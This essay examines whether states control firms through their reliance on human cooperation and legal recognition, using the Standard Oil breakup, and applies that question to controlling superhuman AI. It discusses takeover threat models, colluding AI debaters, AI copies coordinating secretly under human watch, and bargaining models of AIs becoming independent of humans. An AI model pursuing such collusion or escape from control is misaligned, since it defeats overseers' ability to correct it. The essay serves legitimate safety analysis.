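# Whether control of firms depends on their reliance on human cooperation and legal recognition

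## How a state breaks up or takes over a firm, and what the firm depends on

Governments have broken up very powerful firms, nationalized them and forced them to give up profitable practices. Control of a firm here means the power of outsiders, usually a state, to change what the firm does, divide it, take it over or end it, even when its owners and managers object. People who agree that states have this power disagree about its source. Some think it comes from employees, who can stop obeying. Others think it comes from the law, which lets a firm own property, and others still from the state's control of force and physical supplies. The source of this power also matters for AI, because some people infer from the history of firms that states could control powerful AI systems too.

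A state breaks up a firm by dividing it into separate firms, through a court order or a settlement that the firm accepts under threat of one. It takes over a firm by transferring ownership or management to itself or to someone it appoints, which includes nationalization. Private owners still choose the managers of the separate firms after a breakup, while the state or its appointee chooses them after a takeover. Both change who has the authority to give orders, and both rely on people lower down to follow the new orders.

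Courts usually order less than a breakup. *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall, 2001) covers 336 civil monopolization cases that the United States government won or settled between 1890 and 1996. In 172 of them the remedy was behavioral: the court forbade some practice and left the firm whole. Another 69 ended in compulsory licensing of patents or similar property, and 95 in a structural remedy, a change to the firm or the industry itself. Many of the 95 involved small combinations of fish dealers, florists or grocers. Crandall, who had consulted for Microsoft in its antitrust case, found only four or five structural remedies against a single firm that had grown without mergers or conspiracy.

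### Group agents and legal persons

Anyone who speaks of a firm's wishes is treating it as a group agent, meaning an organization, such as a firm or a state, that an observer can describe as having goals and acting on them. The members' actions only have to fit together closely enough for this description to be useful, so the firm does not need to have a mind.

A legal person is anything, human or not, that the law recognizes as able to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. Legal recognition is the law's treatment of an organization as a legal person. According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey et al. v. United States* (1911), the word "person" in the antitrust statute covers a corporation as well as an individual.

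Standard Oil, the petroleum business that John D. Rockefeller and his partners built, was one group agent but dozens of legal persons. In its decree breaking up the company, in *United States vs. Standard Oil Company of New Jersey and Others*, the U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri found that the parent company directed its subsidiaries so that their trade was "all managed as that of a single person". The company's lawyers also called the subsidiaries parts of "a single business organism", hoping to show that there had never been any competition among them to restrain.

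### The breakup of Standard Oil

*Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey v. U S* (1911), Chief Justice White's opinion for the Supreme Court, summarizes the government's account of the firm's history. Rockefeller and others organized the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in 1870, and the government alleged that they and their associates came to control 90 percent of the petroleum business. In 1882 the owners transferred the shares of forty corporations to trustees, who ran them all.

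Ohio attacked this arrangement first. On 2 March 1892 the state's supreme court declared the trust agreement void, and the trustees announced that they would dissolve the trust. According to the later federal complaint, they had controlled eighty-four companies and merely moved the shares of sixty-four of them into some of the other twenty. Ida Tarbell writes of "an apparent dissolution" in a chapter of her history of the company, republished by Observatory as *The Breaking Up of the Trust*. Rockefeller's biographer Ron Chernow, quoted in Acquired's *Standard Oil Part II*, calls the overhaul "mostly shadow play". Ohio's attorney general began contempt proceedings in 1897. In 1899 the owners moved the shares again, to the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey. Its amended charter allowed it to hold stock in other corporations, so it became a holding company, one that controls other companies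 by owning their shares.

On 15 November 1906, the federal government sued seventy-one companies and partnerships and seven men, including Rockefeller, under the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which forbids restraint of trade and monopolization. Only one defendant, the Waters-Pierce Oil Company, was resident in the Missouri district where the government filed, so the court ordered officials to serve papers on the others wherever they could find them. The defendants then had to appear, and witnesses had to testify. The nonresident defendants asked the court to cancel the service, but it refused on 7 March 1907, according to a U.S. Justice Department summary of the case. Staying away would have gained them little, since a court can give judgment against an absent party. They contested the case through lawyers, and the record grew to twenty-three volumes and about 12,000 pages.

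On 20 November 1909, four judges found against the seven men, the New Jersey company and thirty-seven subsidiaries, and dismissed the case against thirty-three other companies. The defendants appealed, and on 15 May 1911 the Supreme Court affirmed the decree with changes.

The decree consisted mostly of prohibitions. It forbade the New Jersey company to vote its shares in the subsidiaries or to direct them by virtue of those shares, and it forbade the subsidiaries to let the parent vote or to pay it dividends. Both prohibitions covered directors, officers, agents, "servants, and employees", so a subsidiary's treasurer who sent a dividend to the parent would have risked punishment for contempt of court along with his company. Binding both sides made defiance hard to organize, because parent directors who ignored the order and voted anyway would still have needed each subsidiary's officers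 to risk punishment by counting the votes and sending the money. But if defiance had been general, the judges would have had only the order itself and whatever marshals the executive chose to send.

The decree next dealt with the parent's shares in its subsidiaries. The parent could no longer vote them or collect dividends on them, but it could distribute them "ratably", in proportion to each stockholder's holding. The decree did not expressly order this distribution, but the Supreme Court read it as in effect a direction to make it. An owner of one percent of the New Jersey parent would receive one percent of its stake in the Buckeye Pipe Line Company, one percent of its stake in Standard Oil of Indiana, and so on. The parent's directors had to approve the transfer and clerks had to record it. If they had refused, the parent would have kept shares it could not use, and its own stockholders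 would have borne the loss. Those stockholders lost very little through compliance, because they ended up owning the same businesses directly.

The circuit judges had allowed thirty days. The Supreme Court extended this to at least six months because the interests were large and complex, and the lower court started the period on 21 June 1911 and could lengthen it. The decree covered thirty-seven subsidiaries, but EBSCO's summary of the case says the parent lost thirty-three. *Studies in Securities*, an old investors' handbook, gives the same number and adds that the parent kept several producing and refining companies and most of its foreign trade.

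Standard was easy to divide in one respect, because its parts were already separate corporations with their own property and the court had only to cut the shareholdings that joined them. The American Tobacco Company, which lost its own antitrust case in the same year, had to distribute shares and also split itself into three companies under the plan in *United States v. American Tobacco*.

With the shares in new hands, stockholders could elect a separate board for each company. The outgoing directors had to leave, and the officers had to accept instructions from the new ones. If a director had refused to leave and claimed the office, employees, banks and customers would have had to decide whose signature counted. The record shows no such dispute. A newspaper report of the time, *Terminates Career*, reported that Rockefeller had resigned as head of the New Jersey company and that no member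 of his family remained among its officers and directors. The new president was John D. Archbold, one of the seven individual defendants. The separate boards did make separate decisions, at least about capital. By 1913, according to the newspaper item *Standard Oil Dividends*, the Kansas company had issued a 100 percent stock dividend and the Indiana company one of 2,900 percent.

Most of the staff kept doing the same work, and the Supreme Court took care that they could. The original decree had barred all the companies from interstate trade until the combination ended. The court removed this ban because a complete stop in the petroleum trade might seriously injure the public. It also made clear that the separated companies could still make ordinary contracts with one another. It had in mind the pipelines, which would now be split among several owners, and the Union Tank Line Company, which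 owned practically all the combination's tank cars. If refinery workers and pipeline crews had walked out, the shares could still have changed hands, but the public would have suffered the injury the court wanted to avoid. Standard Oil Company of New York's *Announcement of Plan for Annuities and Insurance*, written for a workforce that had grown from 8,000 to 45,000, treats the 1903 pension plan as the same employer's plan, which is slight evidence of continuity on the employees' side.

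The division may have done little to change the oil business at first. According to Time's *Standard v. Standard*, the financier J. P. Morgan asked how a court could "compel a man to compete with himself", and his point was initially sound, since the same people owned all the pieces. *Titan Agonistes* (Reksulak, Shughart and colleagues, 2004) reports that Rockefeller's fortune tripled after the order, and concludes that investors expected the remedy to be ineffective. Crandall finds no discernible effect on output or prices, because new producers in Oklahoma, Texas and California were already eroding Standard's position. Over a longer period, *The Growth of Competition Among the Standard Oil Companies* (1967) traces rising competition between the successors as each expanded beyond its assigned territory. The state could divide Standard against its wishes, which is enough for control as defined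 above, but doing so did not make the owners poorer and may not have made kerosene cheaper.

### What the firm depended on

A dependence is a firm's need for something that somebody else can withhold. The Standard case shows five, of unequal weight.

A firm depends first on its employees, and more broadly on human cooperation, which is the willingness of employees, managers, suppliers and customers to keep doing what the firm needs. They can withhold it individually or together. A firm can easily replace one clerk who quits, but would struggle to replace a whole department that quits or takes orders from someone else. A state can influence whether people cooperate by threatening individuals with punishment, as the decree did.

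Standard Oil of New Jersey controlled its subsidiaries by voting the shares it held in them. It relied on courts to recognize its property rights in those shares, because it could not enforce its votes itself. Judges and the officials who carry out their orders can withhold that recognition, and so can a legislature that changes the law.

Banks hold deposits, move payments and lend, and they can refuse to do so by choice or because a government orders it. Standard probably needed to borrow little. Time's *The Standard Oil* puts its net earnings for 1912–18 at $378 million after taxes and its dividends at about $176 million, which left more than half in the business. A firm that can finance its own growth may still need banks to pay its suppliers.

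A government can revoke the licenses it grants firms to exist or to trade, including corporate charters. During the Ohio dispute, the state's lawyers tried to have the Buckeye Pipe Line Company's charter forfeited. This power is limited because another government may grant what the first one refuses, as New Jersey in effect did when it chartered a company that could hold the owners' shares.

The physical inputs Standard needed were crude oil, refineries, pipelines, tank cars and railroad transport. Producers, carriers and landowners could withhold them, and a state could seize them. Standard had reduced this dependence a good deal by owning its refineries and most of its transport, but it controlled very little of the crude oil. White thought this mattered little because control of the refined product gave the firm substantial power over its crude suppliers.

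### Telling an enabling condition from one that was merely present

All five dependences existed in 1911 and the breakup succeeded, but this does not show that it succeeded because of all five. An enabling condition is one without which a given act of control would have failed, even if everything else had stayed the same.

The breakup of Standard Oil is evidence that the parent's control of its subsidiaries depended on property law, but not that it depended on banks. If the parent had ruled through the personal loyalty of the subsidiaries' managers, and share votes had been a formality, an order against voting would not have reduced its control, and the judges would have needed some other instrument. No step of the breakup required a bank to refuse Standard anything, and the decree would probably still have worked if the firm had kept its money in a vault.

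The legal division of Standard Oil did not depend on employees continuing to refine oil, though their work kept the public supplied. Dividing the firm in practice, however, required them to take orders from the new boards. If managers across the subsidiaries had quietly gone on obeying the old headquarters, the thirty-odd firms would have kept operating as one. The federal complaint described something close to this in the years after 1892. Standard relied on employees, courts and charters then too, so these dependences were not sufficient for control. One difference was the reach of the legal orders. Ohio had authority over Ohio corporations, and the owners could move their shares elsewhere. The federal decree bound the parent, the subsidiaries and the leading owners together, and it listed the devices, such as new trustees, by which they might try to rebuild the combination. The circuit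 court also kept its jurisdiction, and the government returned to the same case in 1930 to seek an injunction against a merger of two of the successors. But other things had also changed by 1911, and a single comparison cannot separate the effect of reach from that of, for example, the owners' discovery that they would lose little by obeying.

Two things complicate the test wherever it is applied. First, a threat can be enabling even if nobody carries it out. No marshal had to seize a refinery in 1911, but the defendants may have obeyed because they expected that one could. Second, a condition that the state used may not have been enabling if a substitute was available. If the New Jersey company's directors had refused to sign over the shares, a court might have appointed somebody to sign in their place. In that case, the directors' cooperation was convenient, but only the cooperation of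 the appointee, the clerks and the new boards was necessary. Settling such questions requires cases in which a condition was missing, and a collection of firms chosen because states succeeded in controlling them will contain few.

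## The argument that AI can be controlled because powerful firms were

Standard Oil could do things that no individual could, and it pursued goals that the government opposed. Judges broke it up without needing to understand the whole business or change its goals first. Some people infer from cases like this that states could also control AI systems that outperform every individual human. The inference is appealing because it suggests that states could do this without being very good at giving AI systems acceptable goals or finding out what goals they have. Much AI safety research tries to do one or the other, but governments have controlled firms for more than a century without doing either very well.

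### The case for AI catastrophe, rewritten for corporations

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gave the comparison a precise form. Grace founded AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a disaster about as bad and as permanent. She set out what she took to be the standard argument that superhuman AI would probably cause such a disaster, and then replaced "AI" with "corporation". By "superhuman" she meant only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. With the last steps spelled out, her argument runs:

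1. Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behavior is economically valuable.
2. The outcomes that goal-directed, superhuman corporations aim for will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to write down human values, and a goal such as maximizing revenue can be useful for a while and then destructive once the corporation has enough influence.
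3. Corporations with such goals could take control of the future from humans, either rapidly, through superior technology and strategy, or gradually, by accumulating power and resources.
4. Therefore, corporations will very likely bring about an existential disaster.
5. Corporations have caused real problems but no such disaster, and few people expect one from them.
6. Therefore, at least one of the first three premises is wrong about corporations or leaves out something that restrains them. Anyone who applies the same premises to AI has to say why AI is different.

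Grace uses the phrase "proves too much" for an argument whose reasoning would also lead to a false conclusion. She admits that a couple of the supporting reasons, such as one about machine learning, do not apply to corporations, but she does not think the argument needs them.

Corporations and AI systems may differ most on premise 2. Grace writes that the goals of corporations overlap with human goals enough for many people to favor their existence. A firm's owners and managers also have to live in whatever world it produces. If this overlap has prevented disaster, the history of firms includes no test of whether people can control an agent with goals as bad as premise 2 supposes. The breakup of Standard Oil was not such a test, since its stockholders had little reason to resist it.

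*Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a later version of the standard case that Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart for AI Impacts in 2024, adds the assumption that nobody takes further special action against the risk. The same argument applied to corporations then no longer makes a clearly false prediction, because governments did act against powerful corporations, for example through antitrust law. This makes the record of firms weaker as a refutation of the case for AI risk, but also makes it an example of successful action against a risk. The page still lists corporations among its counterarguments, with a request for an explanation of why they are not an existential risk.

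Grace thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern but did not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. She did not claim that states could control AI because they had controlled firms, which would require the further premise that whatever restrained firms will also restrain AI systems.

### Bowkis's answer to Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, has worried about the lack of examples of "more intelligent things being controlled by… less intelligent things". In *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, Aleksandr Bowkis (2025) replies that nation states and large corporations are examples. They combine the skills and knowledge of many people to do what no individual could, and they can do enormous damage, as when a state starts a war. Bowkis thinks people have still guided them, imperfectly,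 mostly to humanity's benefit.

He concedes that people have controlled these organizations only when a small number of individuals influenced a similarly powerful organization to punish or reward the dangerous one. His examples are state sanctions and European Union legislation against social media companies to limit misinformation, and he adds that such measures have not always worked.

Hinton could use this concession to restate his worry. The federal government that divided Standard Oil had lawyers, marshals and an army, and was more powerful than the company. Less intelligent beings controlled a more intelligent one only in the sense that voters and officials controlled the government, and they could do so partly because it consisted of people like them and could not act without them. Bowkis's example therefore answers Hinton only if humans would have some comparable means of controlling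 whatever controls the AI.

Bowkis himself suggests setting powerful AI systems against one another. In debate, a proposed safety method he describes, two equally capable models argue before a human judge. The method assumes that refuting an opponent's lie is easier than misleading the judge, and Bowkis acknowledges that humans may be unable to judge sufficiently powerful models. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, list a similar counterargument. The counterargument is that companies are more competent than individual humans but do not overpower them, and that people could likewise track which AI systems are trustworthy and have them compete for users. Both proposals fail if the rivals collude, just as a customer cheated by one company gains nothing by going to another if the companies have agreed to cheat.

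### Three explanations of why firms stayed controllable

Grace expected critics to reply that corporations are made of humans, who can rein them in somewhat, that they are not smart enough to destroy the world, or that they are not coherent enough to do so. She answered that the case for AI risk would then have to mention these features to apply to AI and not to corporations. The replies offer three rival explanations of why firms can be controlled: they depend on humans, their capability is limited, or they coordinate poorly.

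According to the dependence explanation, states could control firms because firms needed things that other people could withhold. Grace mentions only the humans inside the firm, but the explanation could also include the courts that recognize its property. A more intelligent Standard Oil would still have needed courts to recognize its shares and officers to count its votes. Its intelligence would have helped it resist control only if it had found a way to do without them.

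The limited-capability explanation holds that firms never became capable enough to defeat the states that governed them. *Are corporations superintelligent?*, from the educational site AISafety.info, applies the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between three ways a large group can be strong, which are doing many things at once, thinking fast, and thinking better than any human. Corporations come close only to the first. They can design every part of a smartphone at once, but they cannot write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

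A simple model shows why extra staff may not help much with an indivisible task. Suppose each employee proposes one strategy, the quality of strategies is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and the firm always picks the best. If the proposals are independent, the best of 10 averages about 123, the best of 100 about 138 and the best of 1,000 about 149. Each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. Real firms would do worse, because colleagues have similar ideas and managers do not always recognize the best one. On a divisible task, such as laying pipeline, ten times the staff may still do nearly ten times the work.

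A firm is poorly coordinated when its members do not work together well enough to use their combined abilities. Grace used the term "coherence", which in this debate means pursuing one consistent set of preferences. A firm whose departments compete for budgets and hide bad news from one another will often lack coherence, even if every employee is very capable.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answer Grace's challenge mainly by comparing the capabilities of corporations and AI systems. They argue that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because each contains relatively few humans and a group of humans cannot increase its capabilities as far as AI systems can. An extremely well-coordinated corporation might become dangerous, but the members of a corporation only partly share one another's values and lose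 a great deal through poor coordination. Their argument does not rely on employees refusing orders or courts withholding recognition. They think economic incentives could lead to very bad outcomes in the long term even without AI, but much more slowly than AI capabilities grow.

Jenner and Treutlein also expect people to keep building more capable AI because the tasks they set it will get harder. For example, winning an election is harder for a party if its opponents have a powerful AI for placing advertisements. They argue that some of these tasks will eventually be harder than disempowering humanity. If so, a state's ability to control a slightly superhuman system the way it controls a firm would not be very reassuring, since more powerful systems would follow.

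Grace's essay contains a partial answer. She compares AI systems with humans who have the latest AI tools, so the level of capability that would be dangerous rises as those tools improve. She also points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his intelligence, worked on it. An AI system could be much more intelligent than any person and still be far less capable than a whole society. This is a reason to expect humans to lose control more slowly, but it does not show that AI would stop improving before it reached the dangerous level. The disagreement is partly about whether AI systems will improve faster than people's ability to control them, and the history of firms provides little evidence about that because no firm could multiply or redesign its own workers.

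The coordination explanation does not fit Standard Oil very well, since the company ran its subsidiaries as one business and the government still broke it up. But defying a court takes more coordination than running refineries. If the subsidiaries' officers would have refused to risk punishment for the owners, the failure to coordinate was also an example of the owners' dependence on the officers' cooperation.

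### Governments as a better comparison

If the greatest danger from AI comes from the most powerful systems, the natural comparison is with the most powerful human organizations, which are governments. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any firm. Governments also have a much less reassuring record than firms. They built large stockpiles of nuclear weapons and apparently came close to using them several times, and some have used their power to bring disaster on millions of people. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also treats history as a warning, and gives concrete precedents for each of thirteen ways in which artificial superintelligence could go wrong.

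Governments may also explain why firms have a better record. No government would knowingly let a firm keep a nuclear arsenal, and a powerful government may well limit a firm that threatens to become a rival. Without governments, some firms might have built such arsenals. If so, the history of firms shows how powerful agents behave when a stronger agent restrains them, which is weak evidence about an AI system that nothing stronger restrains.

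Governments depend on humans too, since they need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, but this did not prevent the disasters. Dependence on humans is therefore not enough to make an organization safe, though it may limit how much harm the organization does. No government has ever ruled everyone, and none seems able to last forever. The limited-capability explanation fits the contrast between governments and firms better than the dependence explanation does, because the more powerful organizations did more harm. But governments also have the right to make laws and raise armies, so they differ from firms in authority as well as ability.

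Voters, rebels and rival states have removed or restrained many governments, and Bowkis counts states among his examples for this kind of reason. A defender of the inference can point to these cases, but they support control over AI only if something comparable could act against an AI system. Some of these checks also took years or required a war.

### Expecting AI to be governed like earlier technologies

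Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) are also optimistic about control, but for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming agents, and object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". According to a course page at Aalborg University, they hold that AI's effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions are sufficient to maintain human control.

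Narayanan and Kapoor's argument differs from Grace's, which grants for the sake of comparison that AI systems may be goal-directed agents, as corporations are. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the agents that states need to control are the people and organizations using AI. The history of antitrust and nationalization then applies directly, because a firm that uses AI still has owners, a bank account and some staff. But their view supports the inference only for AI that remains a tool, and leaves open whether a state could control an AI system that acted on its own goals.

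They also reject scenarios in which AI capabilities increase very suddenly. In the full essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say they are stating a worldview and not answering every counterargument. A critic in *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct but calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs.

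The view affects when to legislate. A review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss recent work, reports that Narayanan and Kapoor consider new laws against catastrophic harms from artificial general intelligence premature, since early laws would aim at the wrong targets. They compare the situation with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could hardly have known what to prepare for. Waiting is reasonable if the means of control will still be available later, but riskier if AI systems could meanwhile become less dependent on human cooperation or more capable than the institutions meant to control them.

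### What each explanation implies for AI

If firms stayed controllable because they depended on human cooperation and legal recognition, states can expect to control an AI system only as long as it needs something that people can withhold. Grace gives a reason to think AI systems will start out dependent in this way. A person's power depends heavily on whether other people employ, pay and listen to them, and humans may choose not to give AI systems the same opportunities. For that dependence to last, people would have to keep limiting these opportunities even when expanding them was profitable.

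If states could control firms because the firms' capabilities were limited, the record of firms is good evidence that states can control AI systems up to some level of capability. That level depends on how capable the state is, including any AI systems it uses. The record would be almost no evidence about systems more capable than a state. Cutting off such a system's money might still slow it down, but success against weaker firms would be little reason to rely on that method.

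If poor coordination kept firms under control, whether AI can be controlled too depends heavily on whether AI systems act together. Systems with conflicting goals might keep one another in check, as competing companies sometimes do. Copies of a single system might share goals more fully than a firm's employees do, which would remove one of the obstacles that Jenner and Treutlein describe. But the copies might still struggle to coordinate in secret while humans watched them.

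Firms may have been controllable for more than one reason: they relied on human cooperation and legal recognition, were weaker than the state, and coordinated imperfectly. If any one of these weaknesses was enough, states would lose control of an AI system only if it had none of them. If control required all three, states might lose control of a system that lacked just one. Evidence from ordinary firms cannot distinguish these possibilities, because nearly all such firms had all three weaknesses. An organization that was weaker than the state but operated without legal recognition would be more informative. If the state could control it as easily as it controls ordinary firms, that would count against legal recognition as an enabling condition.

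## The view that firms are controlled through the people who work for them

A firm can act only if somebody acts for it. Standard Oil could not ship a barrel or pay a dividend unless people did the work, and those people could lose their savings or be jailed. One version of the dependence explanation treats this as the main reason states can control firms. People refuse to do some things for an employer no matter what it offers them, and outsiders can make them refuse other things by threatening them personally.

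Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of superhuman AI, argues along these lines in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety. He says a firm's directors and employees will not go to "literally any lengths" to keep it in business. An executive may turn down a profitable plan because she fears prosecution or cares more about other things. Much legal and social pressure also falls on directors and managers as individuals, whatever happens to the firm's earnings. If a firm had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who arranged it would run the greatest legal risk, but others would get part of the benefit.

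Suppose an illegal scheme would add 100 million dollars to a firm's value, and prosecutors have a one in five chance of uncovering it. If the only penalty is a fine on the firm, the fine must exceed 500 million dollars to make the scheme unprofitable on average. A manager who owns 0.1 percent of the firm gains only 100,000 dollars, and few well-paid managers would accept a one in five risk of prison for that. The state can therefore deter the firm without such a large fine by threatening the manager with prison, as long as the firm needs a manager to carry out the scheme.

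Yudkowsky thinks there are also other reasons why firms are less dangerous than a superhuman AI would be. A company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 could have picked its best player, but it would still have lost to the world champion. Firms also face governments, rivals and trading partners whose members are as intelligent as their own. If these limits alone were enough, states could control firms even if every employee were fanatically loyal.

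### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom. He treated power as a property of the relation between two actors, either of which can be a group. An employer depends more on an engineer the more it wants something she can provide or block, and less if it can get the same thing elsewhere. Her power over the employer equals the employer's dependence on her. Emerson defined this power as the amount of the employer's resistance she could overcome, so she has it even if she never makes a demand.

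The dependence is usually mutual. The engineer needs her wages, though she depends less on this employer if she could easily move to another. In Emerson's theory, two parties who depend on each other equally still have power over each other, and the more they need each other, the more each can make the other do.

For a state to control a firm through its employees, the employees must depend on the state, for example for their freedom and property, more than they depend on the firm. The firm must also depend on those employees, because otherwise it could replace everyone who obeyed the state. Emerson pointed out that power relations are often intransitive, so a state could have power over employees who had power over their firm and still have none over the firm. This could happen if the state could threaten only one employee at a time and the firm could replace them at the same rate.

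Emerson also described how the weaker party in an unequal relation can improve its position. An employer that depends too heavily on its engineer can give up the product she makes possible or train a second engineer. It can give her a title and more money, so that she has more to lose by leaving. Or it can agree with other employers not to hire her. Employees have the same options, and Emerson's example of weaker parties joining together is organized labor. An employer that gets AI to do employees' work uses the same method as one that trains a second engineer.

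### What happens when institutions need people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to whole societies. They call a system, whether a machine or an economy, "aligned" to the degree that it satisfies what people want. People keep institutions aligned explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need their labor and thought. Workers have received about 60 percent of the United States' national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Businesses therefore serve people's wants largely because people have wages to spend, which they earn because businesses need their work.

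States also need people's labor, taxes and compliance. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to run the security services, who can refuse orders or let somebody else overthrow him. Kulveit and colleagues think that this dependence has done more than elections to make states serve their citizens. They claim only that systems which failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed, not that this dependence prevented atrocities.

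Kulveit and colleagues use the rentier state as a historical example of a government that needs its citizens less. It gets much of its income from a source such as oil and relatively little from taxing its citizens, so it can ignore them more easily and use the money to keep the army and the social elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages.

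The example of rentier states supports a narrower conclusion than the argument requires. A rentier state that pays its army well still needs soldiers, so it depends on fewer people but still depends on some. Oil money also lets a government afford more police, and it is hard to separate this effect from that of needing citizens less. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast some of the need that helped to produce them.

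Kulveit and colleagues write about economies, cultures and states, not about how a state controls a particular firm. Their argument matters for firms because governments exercise most of the control over them. A government that no longer needed its citizens might still be able to break up any company, but it would have less reason to do so for the citizens' benefit.

### Mohseni's model of bargaining between humans and AI

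Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks whether being needed is enough to protect people, and answers with a game-theoretic model. The human population and the population of AI systems divide one unit of resources, of which humans get a share x and the AI gets 1 − x. The results that matter most for the dependence view assume that the AI does not care about humans at all, so that it gives them resources only in return for something. They use four quantities:

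- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. It is 0 if the AI can do nothing without humans and 1 if it does not need them.
- x̄ is the smallest share that keeps human labor, institutions and infrastructure going.
- xₕ is the share at which humans are exactly as well off as they were before AI.
- γ is the cost that humans can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce.

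The first part of Mohseni's Theorem 1 gives the condition under which trade can benefit both sides. Some division leaves humans better off than before AI, and the AI better off than it would be with all the resources and no human help, if and only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, xₕ).

Let κ be what the AI produces from all the resources at full productivity. Without humans it produces κθ. If it gives humans a share x of at least x̄, it uses the rest at full productivity and produces κ(1 − x), which is more than κθ only if x is less than 1 − θ. A share below x̄ never helps the AI, because it gives up resources and still works at reduced productivity. Humans gain only if x is more than xₕ. Both sides can therefore gain only if some share is at least x̄, more than xₕ and less than 1 − θ.

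The AI's capability κ multiplies both outputs the AI compares, so it does not affect the comparison. A far more capable AI is as willing to pay for human help as a weak one if both depend equally on that help.

In worked cases, Mohseni measures human welfare as 1 − e⁻ˢˣ, where x is the share of resources humans hold and s is how productively they use it. Before AI, humans held all the resources and s was 1, so welfare was 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.63. AI raises s, so humans can reach the same welfare with a smaller share, xₕ, equal to 1/s. If s is 4, xₕ is 0.25, and as long as x̄ is no larger than that, exchange can protect humans only while θ is below 0.75.

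When θ is 0.6, for example, the AI gains from giving humans any share between x̄ and 0.4. A share of 0.3 leaves it with 70 percent of its full output, compared with 60 percent alone, and raises human welfare to about 0.70. When θ is 0.8, the AI will give up less than 0.2. Even a share of 0.2 would leave human welfare at about 0.55, lower than before AI.

The second part of Theorem 1 adds the cost γ, for values of γ no larger than θ. An AI that expects to lose γ in a conflict will accept a somewhat worse deal to avoid one. A division that it prefers to conflict, and that leaves humans better off than before AI, exists only if

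xₕ < 1 − θ + γ.

Such a division is guaranteed if x̄ is also below 1 − θ + γ. For a fully independent AI, with θ equal to 1, it exists exactly when xₕ is less than γ. If xₕ is 0.25 and θ is 0.9, dependence alone gives humans too little leverage, because 1 − θ is only 0.1. A γ of 0.2 raises the total to 0.3, which is enough if x̄ is also below 0.3. But if the AI became four times as capable while the absolute damage humans could do stayed the same, γ would fall to 0.05 and the total to 0.15.

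In such a model, a strike works through the firm's dependence, 1 − θ, and a court penalty works through γ. If the same reasoning holds for firms, a state could control a firm that needed no employees by imposing large enough costs on it. That counts against treating human cooperation as an enabling condition in every case, although the state would still need people or machines to impose the costs.

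Neither condition guarantees that humans do well. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power pays humans only enough to keep them working, unless they could do better by refusing any deal. If s is 4 and x̄ is 0.1, that payment gives humans a welfare of about 0.33, roughly half what they had before, even if the AI cannot produce anything without them. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. The condition in the first part of Theorem 1 held in 62.3 percent of them, but humans ended up better off without any alignment in only 36.8 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not estimates of how likely either outcome is.

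The model concerns human welfare, not the control of firms. A firm can pay its workers poorly even if it could not run for a day without them, and well-paid workers may have no say in what their firm does. A model of control would instead predict whether a firm obeys an order from the state. The firm would obey if the output it expected to lose when staff withdrew their cooperation, plus any penalties the state could impose, exceeded what it would gain by defiance. The lost output counts only if the staff really would withdraw.

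Mohseni also assumes, rather than derives, that θ rises as AI becomes more capable. New tasks for humans might keep appearing, so the AI could remain dependent on them. The theorem shows what would follow if AI became more independent, but it isn't evidence that this will happen.

### When dependence favors aligned behavior

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask whether competition among AI systems would favor those that help humans, even if no system planned to bargain. In their model, it does so only if the systems depend on humans and humans accurately direct their support to the systems that have helped them.

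The model describes lineages, groups of AI systems that share the same technology, such as copies of one model family. In each training cycle, a copy either uses all its resources to replicate or devotes a fraction c of them to a service for humans, which Lo and Zhao call the aligned action. A shock, such as a flaw in the shared software, then hits the whole lineage with probability p. After a shock, copies survive only if humans or the lineage itself can restore them. Humans restore an aligned copy with probability q and a self-directed one with probability 1 − q, so q measures how well they can tell the two apart.

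Helping humans slows a lineage's growth in normal times, but works as insurance against shocks. A lineage that never helps will outgrow its rivals for a while, but if it cannot restore itself and humans never restore unhelpful copies by mistake, the first shock destroys it. When restoration is the only support humans give and q is more than one half, selection favors lineages in which the share of aligned actions is

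f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − q + R)/(2q − 1),

where R is the lineage's capacity to restore itself divided by the human capacity to restore it. If the formula gives a negative number, the favored share is zero, and if it gives more than 1, the share is 1.

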